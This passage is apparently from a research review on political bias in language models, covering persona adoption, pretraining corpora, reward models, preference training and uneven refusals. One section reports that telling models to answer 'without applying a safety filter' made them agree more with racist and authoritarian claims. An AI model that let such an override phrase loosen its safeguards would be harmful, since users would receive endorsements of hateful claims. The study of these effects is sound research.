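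This is the opposite of the result for the seven commercial models, whose economic shares were nearly equal but whose social shares were not. The studies used different models, questionnaires and persona texts, and one measured coordinates while the other counted answers. Neither remaining gap is therefore good evidence that models generally favor one side.

### The left-wing authoritarian

*Navigating the digital spectrum* reports that the left-authoritarian persona was the hardest to elicit. The models gave left-wing economic answers as instructed, but their social answers pointed in the authoritarian direction only 48% of the time. The paper describes this as a failure to move most models in the requested social direction.

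Without a persona, only 37% of the social answers pointed in the authoritarian direction, so the persona did move the answers that way, by 11 points on average and to some extent in all seven models. These figures suggest that the shift was large enough to cancel the models' libertarian lean but too small to make them agree with the persona.

Refusals do not explain the shortfall. When the models explained their answers before choosing, a search found refusal phrases in only 0.04% of the explanations for these social statements. One Gemma model rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality, and rejected "an eye for an eye" in favor of rehabilitation and addressing the social causes of crime. A left-wing authoritarian could hold both views, but the PCT counts them as libertarian.

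The questionnaire may therefore be partly at fault, because Sakhawat and colleagues found only a weak link between the PCT's social axis and attitudes to authority. The commercial models that reached the left-authoritarian quadrant on the government axis also remained culturally progressive, which fits this interpretation. The researchers do not choose between this explanation and ones based on training.

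One of their prompt variations shows how much coordinates and agreement can differ. They told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In the written-answer experiment, this moved the social score 0.59 to 3.12 points toward authoritarianism in all 12 model variants (counting the Qwen models twice, with and without reasoning). With no persona, the models became more willing to agree that one race is superior, that one-party states are more efficient and that astrology explains things accurately.

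This general willingness to agree did not make the models better at playing their roles. Agreement with the persona clearly rose in 18 of 48 combinations of model variant and persona, and clearly fell in 15. A persona has to reject some statements as well as accept others, so the same instruction moved some personas closer to their positions and others further away.

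## Pretraining text as a cause

In the 2026 studies, much of the difference between left and right personas came from the models' starting positions, which were usually left of centre. Pretraining text is the earliest possible source of that lean.

Pretraining text could make some political personas easier to adopt in two ways. The corpus may contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text, giving the model a left-leaning default, so a conservative persona requires a larger change from its usual answers (the default hypothesis). The corpus may also contain better material for some personas than for others, so the model portrays those personas more faithfully whatever its default leaning (the material hypothesis).

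If the default hypothesis is right, a base model should already lean left, and personas on both sides should cover about the same share of the distance available to them. If the material hypothesis is right, a base model should play one side better even after correcting for its starting position, and training it on more text from the weaker side should improve that side's persona. Both hypotheses could be true.

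### Further training on partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether a corpus can shift a model's politics by continuing the pretraining of two existing models on partisan text. The models were GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, and RoBERTa, which learns to fill in missing words. The researchers built six corpora of about the same size, three from news outlets and three from Reddit, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning corpus from each source. They removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful.

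They then tested each version of the models on the PCT. For RoBERTa, they compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose" filling the blank in "I ... with this statement". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, and another model judged whether the reply expressed agreement with it.

Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. In the clearest case, training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the authoritarian side, to −3.03, on the libertarian side. Most of the other shifts were small, and training RoBERTa for longer or on more partisan text did not push it to the extremes. Models trained on text from after Donald Trump took office in January 2017 mostly ended up further from the centre than those trained on earlier text from the same kinds of source.

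The versions of the model differed only in the added text, so this experiment shows that text can cause a political shift. RoBERTa started on the authoritarian side, so left-leaning text could move it further. Most of today's assistants start on the opposite side.

However, partisan text may affect a model differently when it is added at the end of training than when it is mixed into a full corpus. Both models date from 2019, and the researchers gave them no personas, so the results are evidence only about the default hypothesis.

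The added text affected hate speech detection as well as questionnaire answers. After further training to detect hate speech, the RoBERTa versions previously trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hatred of Black people, while those previously trained on right-leaning text were better at detecting hatred of white people. The differences were about two percentage points or less.

### Why base models score near the centre

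The default hypothesis implies that base models lean left before assistant training. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. On the Political Compass Test, the conversational models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis. The base models scored very close to the centre, about where random answers would put them.

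This is weak evidence against the hypothesis because base models often fail to answer the question. On average, 42% of their replies were invalid, compared with 11% for the conversational models. Rozado retried each question up to ten times and used GPT-3.5 to match replies to the tests' answer options. When he checked samples by hand, he agreed with 93% of the labels for conversational models but only 56% for base models, a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

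Errors like these pull a score toward the centre. Suppose a base model's real answers would place it at −4, but only 41% of its answers are recorded correctly and the rest are random. Random answers average roughly zero, so the model scores 0.41 × −4 ≈ −1.6. If the model also contradicts itself, its score moves even closer to zero.

Rozado points out that a score near the centre can come from moderate views on everything or from left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel out. He thinks the base models resemble the second case, and he calls their results inconclusive. A lean from pretraining could also stay hidden until later training, even if politically neutral, teaches the model to answer questions coherently.

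*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) again placed base models near the centre on three orientation tests, but found a very mild left lean with three other methods. One would expect this if incoherent answers were hiding a weak lean.

OpinionQA doesn't require labelling replies, but it may also miss a weak lean. Santurkar and colleagues used it and found that OpenAI's base model matched both political sides about equally. A base model that spreads its probability almost evenly across the answer options would resemble every group to a similar degree, even if it leaned slightly to one side.

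Rozado also trained GPT-3.5 on articles and book excerpts from one political side at a time, along with synthetic answers. About seven million tokens (words or parts of words) per side were enough to produce a left-wing model and a right-wing one, and he describes the effect as symmetric. This was further training of an assistant, so it provides little evidence about pretraining, but it shows that a modest amount of right-leaning text can overcome a left-leaning default.

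### Meta's claim about internet text

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it claimed in a blog post quoted by 404 Media that all leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics. Meta adopted the default hypothesis as its explanation: "This is due to the types of training data available on the internet."

This is Meta's explanation for its own product, and outsiders can't check it against Llama's training data, which Meta had not disclosed, according to Gizmodo. Experts cited in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) saw the announcement more as an effort to satisfy right-wing critics of "woke" AI than as an attempt at neutrality.

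### Political content in open corpora

Some developers publish their training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the pretraining data of three model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which they chose because their pretraining data did not overlap. They left out code and mathematics. For OLMo 3, they also examined the data for instruction tuning (SFT) and preference training (DPO).

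Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of them broke ties. Their instructions were to consider partisan vocabulary, the positions a document supported, and what it emphasised or omitted.

| Data | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
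| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 SFT data | Instruction tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 DPO data | Preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus. The real left-to-right ratios may be higher, because the classifier missed a larger share of left-leaning text. On human-labelled news articles, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles and 59% of the left-leaning ones. False positives are harder to assess. About 95% of the pretraining documents were classified as neutral, so misclassifying even a small share of neutral text as political could noticeably change the political counts.

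The researchers also found that left-leaning news outlets supplied 1.34% of RefinedWeb and right-leaning outlets 0.22%. But their list contained 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, which may account for some of the gap.

To connect the data to the models, Ceron and colleagues measured stances on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and environmental protection. If S documents support a policy and O documents oppose it, the corpus's stance is

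(S − O) / (S + O).

The researchers measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting guides, each in 72 versions. Across the eight issues, the average correlation between the stances of models and data was 0.88. The correlation was already 0.92 between OLMo 3's base model and its main pretraining corpus, and it was 0.96 between the SFT model and its own training data. The base model's stances were also in the same direction as those of the later versions, although base models gave weaker and less consistent answers. For Pythia, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

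These results are better evidence than Rozado's scores that base models lean left, but they do not show that each model learned its stances from its own corpus. The average correlation between the four pretraining corpora is 0.96, so a model should match another family's corpus almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence shows only an association.

The counts are also relevant to the material hypothesis, although the study tested no personas. Right-leaning documents make up only 2.17% of the Dolma 3 sample, but the whole corpus is about four terabytes. If those documents are of typical length, they amount to tens of gigabytes of text. So a model trained on this corpus is unlikely to play conservatives badly just because it has seen too little of their writing.

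Pretraining text may contain better material for a political persona on some subjects than on others. Left-leaning documents focused more on minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones focused more on taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A model might therefore write more readily as a conservative about taxes than about housing.

If more text alone made models better at a persona, they should play the left better even after correcting for their starting position. In two 2026 studies, the gaps that remained after this correction were in the opposite direction. The models tested by Bućan and colleagues followed the authoritarian persona more fully than the libertarian one, and those in *Navigating the digital spectrum* covered more of the available distance toward the economic right than toward the left.

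Despite this objection, the material hypothesis could still be right if the kind of text mattered more than the amount. Right-wing text might be more distinctive, or left-wing writers might describe conservatives so often that models learn a vivid stereotype of them. No study of the corpora has tested either possibility.

### A base model that writes in partisan voices

Testing the material hypothesis requires evidence from base models in political roles. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training as an assistant by giving both versions 84 unfinished sentences. None of the sentences assigned a persona, but some named a political organisation, which can work as an implied cue.

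The base model completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." in the voice of the conservative think tank, praising free enterprise and limited government. Its completion of a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union referred to the organisation as "we". On political issues, it generated text describing abortion access as "a right, not a privilege" but Medicare for All as "a disaster for the American people". The trained model described the organisations from the outside and gave several perspectives on the issues.

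Pretraining had therefore given the model material for both sides. These examples can't show which side it imitated better, because Tam did not rate how accurate or convincing the completions were.

Tam also measured the models' internal states along a scale from Democratic to Republican text. The base model's scores had more than three times the spread of the trained model's. But the scale came from the trained model, and Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as left-wing or right-wing.

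Santurkar and colleagues found that persona prompts produced similar gains for every group, which is slight evidence against the material hypothesis. But they described the pattern for base and trained models together, so it could hide a difference among the base models.

### Political directions inside a model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, that uses these numbers to predict a property of the text, such as its author's party. The formula's weights define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can then add more of that direction while the model writes, a technique called activation steering. If this changes the politics of what the model writes, the direction affects the output.

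Kim, Evans and Schein applied it to politics in 2025. They based their probes on DW-NOMINATE scores, which use votes to place members of the US Congress on a liberal-conservative scale. Zhang's University of Chicago master's thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026), describes their result as predictable movement to the left or right. This shows that a model can move in both directions, but not that one direction is easier.

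In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered models in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French using the difference between the average activations for two opposing classes of text. They report that this reliably moved the models' PCT answers toward other ideological positions. Their claim is again about whether the models' politics can be controlled, not about which side takes less effort.

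Gurgurov and colleagues also gave the Political Compass Test to seven instruction-tuned models in 14 languages, without steering. English answers tended to be strongly left-libertarian, while one model, Aya-Expanse 8B, was firmly on the authoritarian right in Turkish. Differences in the pretraining text for each language could explain this, which would support the default hypothesis. But they say the English results could reflect either pretraining data or later training.

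In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam steered the trained version of Llama 3.1 8B by equal amounts in both directions on 150 prompts. The model's output described Medicare for All as "more equitable and effective" when steered left and as "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. Steering did not work as expected on some prompts. For example, the output still warned against repealing Obamacare when steered right.

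Tam describes how the text changed but does not compare the size of the left and right shifts. When Tam removed the political direction, some completions still leaned left, and at least one leaned right. Tam mentions the training corpus and left-leaning raters as possible reasons for a remaining left lean, but does not test either.

Zhang did find that the liberal persona was more stable than the conservative one. Zhang asked three chat models, answering as a liberal or a conservative, whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, while steering them along a liberal-conservative direction. The liberal persona consistently chose Biden, however strongly Zhang steered it to the right. With the conservative persona, rightward steering moved Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B slightly toward Trump but made Llama 2 7B more likely to choose Biden.

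The thesis suggests RLHF as a plausible cause, but it tests no base models, so it cannot separate the effects of RLHF from those of pretraining. Zhang also suggests that the persona prompt may already have moved the models so far that steering could add little. The difference may also be specific to voting, because when Llama 2 judged whether political statements were biased, steering it left or right had roughly equal and opposite effects.

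In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) studied how ordinary persona prompts affect activations. They told eight instruction-tuned models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, then measured how the models represented thousands of common words. For each word, they calculated how much closer it was to "good" than to "bad", and to "liberal" than to "conservative".

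In Llama 3.1 8B without a system prompt, how close a word was to "liberal" was almost uncorrelated with how close it was to "good" (0.02). The correlation rose to 0.75 under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona it was −0.79, meaning that words closer to "liberal" tended to be further from "good".

The comparison depends on the baseline, as it does for questionnaires. When the prompt asked for "a helpful AI assistant", the correlation was 0.21. Relative to that baseline, the liberal persona raised the correlation by 0.54 and the conservative persona lowered it by 1.00.

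Kozlowski and colleagues also trained simple word models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the two sides' word models resembled the differences between the language models' liberal and conservative personas, with an average correlation of 0.64. This suggests that the personas reproduce patterns in real partisan text.

The correlation uses the difference between the two sides, so it does not show which persona is more faithful. A better test of the material hypothesis would compare each persona separately with its own side's text. It would also have to include base models, because instruction tuning could have changed how well the models play either role.

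### Which hypothesis has direct evidence

Only the default hypothesis has direct evidence. When Feng and colleagues changed the pretraining text, their models' political leanings shifted, although the models were small and old. The hypothesis is also consistent with the larger rightward shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel measured.

The material hypothesis remains possible, but no one has tested it directly. Researchers could pretrain otherwise identical base models on different mixtures of left-leaning and right-leaning text, then compare how accurately each model portrays left-leaning and right-leaning personas. The hypothesis would gain support if extra conservative text improved the conservative persona by more than the change in the model's starting position could explain.

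The default hypothesis may explain only part of an assistant's lean. The political documents in OLMo 3's later training data are more heavily left-leaning than those in its pretraining corpus, so later training could strengthen a lean that began with pretraining.

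## Raters and reward models as a cause

A political lean that begins in pretraining can grow or shrink while developers turn the base model into an assistant. Human raters can influence it at this stage, even if nobody tells them to favour a side.

### From a rater's choice to a model's answer

Once a reward model has learned from raters' rankings, the gap between the scores *r* that it gives two answers predicts how often raters prefer one to the other:

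probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If 60% of raters prefer a liberal answer to an equally well-written conservative one, the liberal answer scores higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

RLHF includes a penalty for moving the assistant too far from the model it started as. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the theoretical end point of this training, which implies that

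new odds of A against B = old odds × e^(β(r(A) − r(B))),

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. DPO rests on the same mathematics.

If β is 1, a model that used to give the two answers equally often will give the liberal one 60% of the time, just as the raters would. If β is 10, it will do so 98% of the time. A modest majority among raters can therefore lead the model to give the same answer nearly every time, which may partly explain why the RLHF model that Santurkar and colleagues tested put almost all its probability on one option.

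Raters also reward answers that do what the prompt asked, which should help every persona. In an invented example, a model expresses the assigned stance 80% of the time for both a liberal and a conservative persona. When two answers differ only in whether they follow the instruction, 75% of raters prefer the one that does. The raters also have the 60–40 preference for liberal content, and β is 1.

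| | Before training | Reward for following instructions only | Both preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal persona | 80% | 92% | 95% |
| Conservative persona | 80% | 92% | 89% |

Liu and colleagues found that Llama 2-Chat played both liberal and conservative personas better than models that had only instruction tuning, but the improvement was larger for the liberal persona. When the prompt specifies no persona, only the raters' preference for liberal content has an effect, so the default answers move left. The same raters can therefore shift a model's defaults to the left and still make it better at playing a conservative.

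### What OpenAI recorded about its raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant trained with RLHF. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nearly 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. The survey had no question about politics.

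Only about three of the respondents (17%) were American, while 22% were Filipino and another 22% Bangladeshi. Young graduates in the United States lean liberal, but their voting patterns are a poor guide to what the other raters thought about gun laws or the size of the federal government. An earlier OpenAI survey, reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), covered 21 raters who were more likely to be White and American, so the workforce also changed between projects.

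How raters were selected may matter more than their age or education. OpenAI's researchers labelled texts for sensitive content, including political material, and preferred applicants whose labels matched theirs, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. They did not select for party or ideology, but an applicant with a very different idea of what counts as offensive political speech would have been less likely to get the job. The researchers' judgement could therefore influence the model even if the raters were politically mixed.

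Most of the raters' work had little to do with politics. Among the prompts used to train the reward model, 7.7% asked for opinionated content and 1.1% for a moral judgement. During training, raters put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and the later evaluation instructions defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention. If a user asked for a conservative speech, a rater who applied that definition strictly would prefer a good one to a bad one, whatever the rater's own politics.

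### Reward models and political statements

Researchers can test a reward model directly by having it score political statements. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and similar in length and style. Three publicly available reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

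The team then tried to remove subjective preference from the training. They built reward models from Pythia base models of three sizes and trained them to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets of facts, including one on school science and one of claims based on Wikipedia. Of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, 11 produced a reward model that preferred left-leaning statements.

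Political content in the datasets does not explain this result, because about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others concerned politics, and the researchers removed it. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning statements shared a style, such as more frequent use of "not". A simple model given only short word sequences reproduced the lean on one of the four datasets but showed no clear relationship to it on the others.

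The size and direction of the lean depended on the topic. The study's estimates for the three public reward models imply that left-leaning statements scored 1.37 points higher on climate change, 0.54 higher on LGBTQ+ rights and 0.35 higher on immigration, while right-leaning statements scored 0.13 higher on taxation. A general bias toward left-leaning statements would not produce the reversal on taxation. These gaps also don't match the pattern across issues in Liu and colleagues' study very well. Llama 2-Chat became much better at arguing the liberal side on immigration, where these reward models leaned left only slightly, though its own reward model may have behaved differently.

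In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined whose opinions reward models match. She scored every answer option in the OpinionQA polls with seven reward models, converted the scores into a distribution of opinions and compared it with the answers of demographic groups. The match was closest for people from the American South who had less formal education, and weaker for people at the ideological extremes. The groups with the closest match were fairly consistent across the seven models.

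This seems to contradict the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found, even though both studies tested UltraRM and a DeBERTa-based model from OpenAssistant. The difference probably comes from how they measured opinion. If a reward model gives four options nearly equal scores, its spread of opinion is nearly flat and resembles that of a divided group more than a united one, even if the left-leaning option always scores a little higher. RLHF responds to that small difference, so the paired statements are the more relevant test for predicting how a model will change.

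### Values that come from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so the reward model's preferences may not all come from raters. Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each one prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible answer. Earlier work had found that when one developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest.

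Among the ten reward models, those based on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and those based on Gemma to words about relationships. The Llama and Gemma base models differed in the same way before any preference training. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of the gap took about 100,000 comparisons, which was not enough for reward models based on a third family, Qwen. A pair of reward models from another team still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons.

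The experiment did not measure left against right, and the moral words the models favoured don't belong clearly to either side: authority and fairness for the Llama models, and care, loyalty and sanctity for the Gemma models. But it does show that a reward model's lean is not good evidence of its raters' lean. Fulay and colleagues built their fact-trained reward models on Pythia, which was trained on the Pile. Of the pretraining corpora Ceron and colleagues compared, the Pile had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. The reward models may have inherited their political lean from that text, and the factual training may only have brought it out.

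### Training on liberal and conservative raters

A better way to isolate the raters' influence is to keep the model fixed and change who judges its answers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. Conservatives rated the answers about 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did. Political orientation made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity, helpfulness or stereotyping.

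The researchers then used DPO to train separate versions of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from liberals and conservatives. The versions trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher for emotional awareness (p = 0.010). Training on those ratings made no detectable difference to toxicity.

This is evidence that raters' politics can change a model even when nobody mentions politics to the raters, but the effect is small and concerns emotional tone. GPT-4o mini did the scoring, which gave the liberal-trained versions an advantage if it scores emotional awareness more as liberals would. Raters within each camp also disagreed a great deal (on toxicity, agreement was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, where 1 is perfect), so "liberal feedback" was far from a single set of preferences. Ali and colleagues did not ask the trained models for political opinions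 or assign them political personas.

### One model at each stage of training

A finished assistant's political lean could come from instruction tuning or from preference training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) separated the two by testing models repeatedly during training. They started from four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters each, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3.

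Their test had 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. The models wrote five answers to each question, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%. For each stage, the study reports the change in the average probability of each stance.

Instruction tuning used either WildChat, which consists of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which consists of synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 0.15. The models reproduced the stances in their training examples, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat texts were neutral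 and 67% of the Alpaca texts were supportive.

The researchers then applied three methods of preference training: PPO (the usual algorithm for RLHF), DPO, and SimPO (a simplified relative of DPO). The next table shows the changes when they used UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset.

| Topic | PPO: support / oppose | DPO: support / oppose | SimPO: support / oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 / +0.01 | +0.07 / +0.06 | +0.11 / 0.00 |
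| Immigration | +0.11 / 0.00 | +0.02 / +0.10 | +0.18 / −0.01 |
| Climate change | +0.20 / −0.01 | +0.01 / +0.10 | +0.27 / −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, which understates the result for climate change. SimPO's shift of 0.27 on that topic is larger than Alpaca's effect on support for immigration. Instruction tuning still produced the largest and fastest changes overall, but the largest was toward neutrality rather than the left.

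The three methods learned from the same preferences, yet PPO and SimPO mainly increased support while DPO mainly increased opposition on immigration and climate change. If the judges' politics had determined the outcome, the methods should have moved the model in the same direction. All three did make neutral answers less frequent on every topic.

Preference training usually had a weak effect because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard datasets mostly took the same stance and differed instead in tone, length or style. To test this explanation, the researchers created 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing answer, and consistently marked one stance as preferred. When they preferred the supportive answers, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. When they preferred the opposing answers, DPO shifted the model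 toward opposition, but opposition did not become its main stance. PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model explains its lack of change, and weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

Preference training can thus change a model's politics if the compared answers clearly disagree, which they rarely do in ordinary preference data. DPO shifts a model most easily when it already tends toward the preferred stance.

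Other stage-by-stage evidence comes from OLMo 3, whose base model already leaned the same way as its later versions. Ceron and colleagues found that its instruction-tuning data took a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining corpora on five of eight policy issues, and its DPO data did so on three. Both datasets took stronger stances on social welfare and liberal social values. Liu and colleagues found some of the largest liberal gains in Llama 2-Chat on similar subjects, including government help for people in need and same-sex marriage. The models are different, so the overlap is only suggestive.

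*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), an earlier study of OLMo, compared the model's views on 32 US Supreme Court cases with its later training data and found no significant correlation. But the instruction data had relevant documents for only 15 of the cases and the preference data for only 10, so the test could easily have missed a correlation.

Instruction tuning does not determine every value. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct's preference for harmless options did not increase during instruction tuning but rose sharply during DPO. A reasoning version of OLMo 3 went through the same stages without the rise. Its DPO data compared the work of a strong and a weak reasoner, while the Instruct model's data compared chat answers. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' explanation, because in both cases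 the effect of preference training depends on how the better answer differs from the worse one.

### When models replace the raters

If raters' own politics were the main cause of the lean, replacing them with a language model should reduce it. Bhatia and colleagues' study included UltraFeedback, a dataset of judgements by AI, and HH-RLHF, a dataset of judgements by people. On abortion, training on either one left the stances from instruction tuning largely in place, and the human judgements did not produce a distinctive shift.

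The public reward models are consistent with this. UltraRM, from the team that created UltraFeedback, had the strongest left lean of the three that Fulay and colleagues tested. It is also the largest of the three, and the lean grew with size, so AI feedback may not be the reason. Still, a reward model evidently can have a strong lean without having learned only from people.

Human preferences can also reach a model indirectly. GPT-3.5 had been trained on human feedback before it wrote the answers in WildChat, so a model that learns from those answers may pick up what GPT-3.5's raters liked. An AI judge trained on human feedback may pass on its raters' preferences in the same way. Replacing people with a model at one stage therefore doesn't remove the influence people had on that model. These comparisons count against the view that each new model leans left because of its own raters, but they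 are much weaker evidence about whether raters contributed to the lean originally.

### From default answers to personas

Nearly all of this evidence concerns default answers, and it is uncertain whether it extends to personas. A reward model could score left-leaning statements higher in general but still score a conservative statement higher when the prompt asks for one. Elle tested something similar by adding descriptions of a person to the prompts, in the three formats that Santurkar and colleagues used. The reward models' opinions barely changed (effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15), and in most cases they matched the target group better without the description.

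A reward model whose scores don't depend on the persona would score the same opinions highest for every role, and RLHF with that reward model would make personas with other opinions harder to adopt. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the RLHF models were better than the instruction-tuned ones at voicing both liberal and conservative stances. Either an assigned role affects reward models' scores more for written answers than for poll options, or the models learned to follow such instructions from another part of their training. Elle's tests covered many kinds of description, including sex, age and politics, and used reward models from 2023.

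*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) comes closest to comparing base models with their trained versions under political steering. In three open-weight model families, the instruction-tuned versions were clearly to the left of their base models, and changing the prompt prefix did not bring them over to the right. The base models stayed near the centre, but their answers were poor and their scores very uncertain, so they don't prove that a model is easier to steer before instruction tuning. The failure to move right also does not hold for models in general, since the commercial models that Bućan and colleagues tested in 2026 moved most of the way to the economic right when given a detailed persona.

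The evidence that raters influence a model's politics is therefore stronger for its defaults than for its personas. Raters' politics can change how a model writes, and several reward models prefer left-leaning statements, although part of that preference may come from pretraining. In the most detailed stage-by-stage study, instruction tuning changed default stances more than preference training did. A model with a more left-leaning default would have further to move to adopt a right-wing persona, so raters could affect displacement indirectly. The main evidence for a direct effect, in which raters' politics make liberal personas easier to voice, is still the larger liberal gain in Llama 2-Chat, but Liu and colleagues did not measure or vary the politics of its raters.

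## Safety rules and neutrality training as a cause

Raters can shift a model's political leaning without anyone asking them to. Developers also shape political answers deliberately, by training models to refuse hateful or extremist content, to avoid giving their own political opinions, and to treat opposing views even-handedly.

Safety rules and neutrality training should affect personas in different ways. A ban on hateful content covers particular statements, so it should cause refusals or diluted answers on a few issues, mostly for personas that hold the banned views. Training a model not to share opinions should mainly make it hedge when it has no persona, which leaves more room for a persona to move its answers in either direction. Training for even-handedness should add caveats and counterarguments to partisan text from both sides.

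### How a rule without partisan wording can affect one side more

A rule against disparaging people for their religion, nationality or sex doesn't mention any political party, but it restricts a persona more if its typical opinions include more criticism of the groups the rule protects.

In a hypothetical example, such a rule makes a model refuse 20% of requests under a conservative persona and 5% under a liberal one. When the model does answer, it expresses the assigned stance 95% of the time with either persona. If researchers count refusals as failures, the success rates are 76% and 90%. If they exclude refusals, both rates are 95% and the results no longer show the rule's effect.

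Models also apply such rules unevenly. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how often models refused harmful requests about different groups. Among religious groups, all the models refused most often for Jews or Muslims, while Christians and atheists were repeatedly among the three groups with the lowest refusal rates. Among nationalities, Mexicans had one of the three highest refusal rates in every model, and Americans had one of the lowest. Models would probably refuse a persona hostile to Islam or Mexican immigration more often than an equally insulting one hostile to Christianity or the United States, though the study did not test political personas.

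*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When asked to attack Christianity, the model wrote a long critique of the religion's institutions and history, but when asked to attack Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and offered to criticise specific doctrines or movements instead. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

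Uneven protection could explain why Llama 2-Chat was no better at arguing against same-sex marriage in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Llama 2 models were unusually cautious. When Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open-weight models to rate how offensive a text was in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, the two Llama 2 models refused 77% and 87% of the time, and no other model refused more than 24%. A model that refuses so often may also have softened its statements against same-sex marriage. The success rates in Liu and colleagues' experiment can't confirm this, because softened statements and badly argued ones both lower them.

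### Refusals by political side

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues gave the models 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability, but none based on politics. A persona alone could cause refusals. On the offensiveness task, Gemma 2 9B refused 0.03% of requests without a persona and 13.18% with one. Across models, Black and white personas led to the most refusals (14.7% and 12.3%), compared with 5.6% for Christians and 4.5% for atheists. The subject of race therefore seems to have triggered caution, whichever race the prompt named. The newest Llama and Qwen models almost never refused, and the researchers conclude that the choice of model and task matters more than the persona.

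The best comparison by political side comes from the user biographies that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues invented. Most of the open-weight models they tested refused less than 1% of the time. Three models refused more often and differed clearly by the user's ideology:

| Model | Liberal user | Neutral user | Conservative user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
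| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% |

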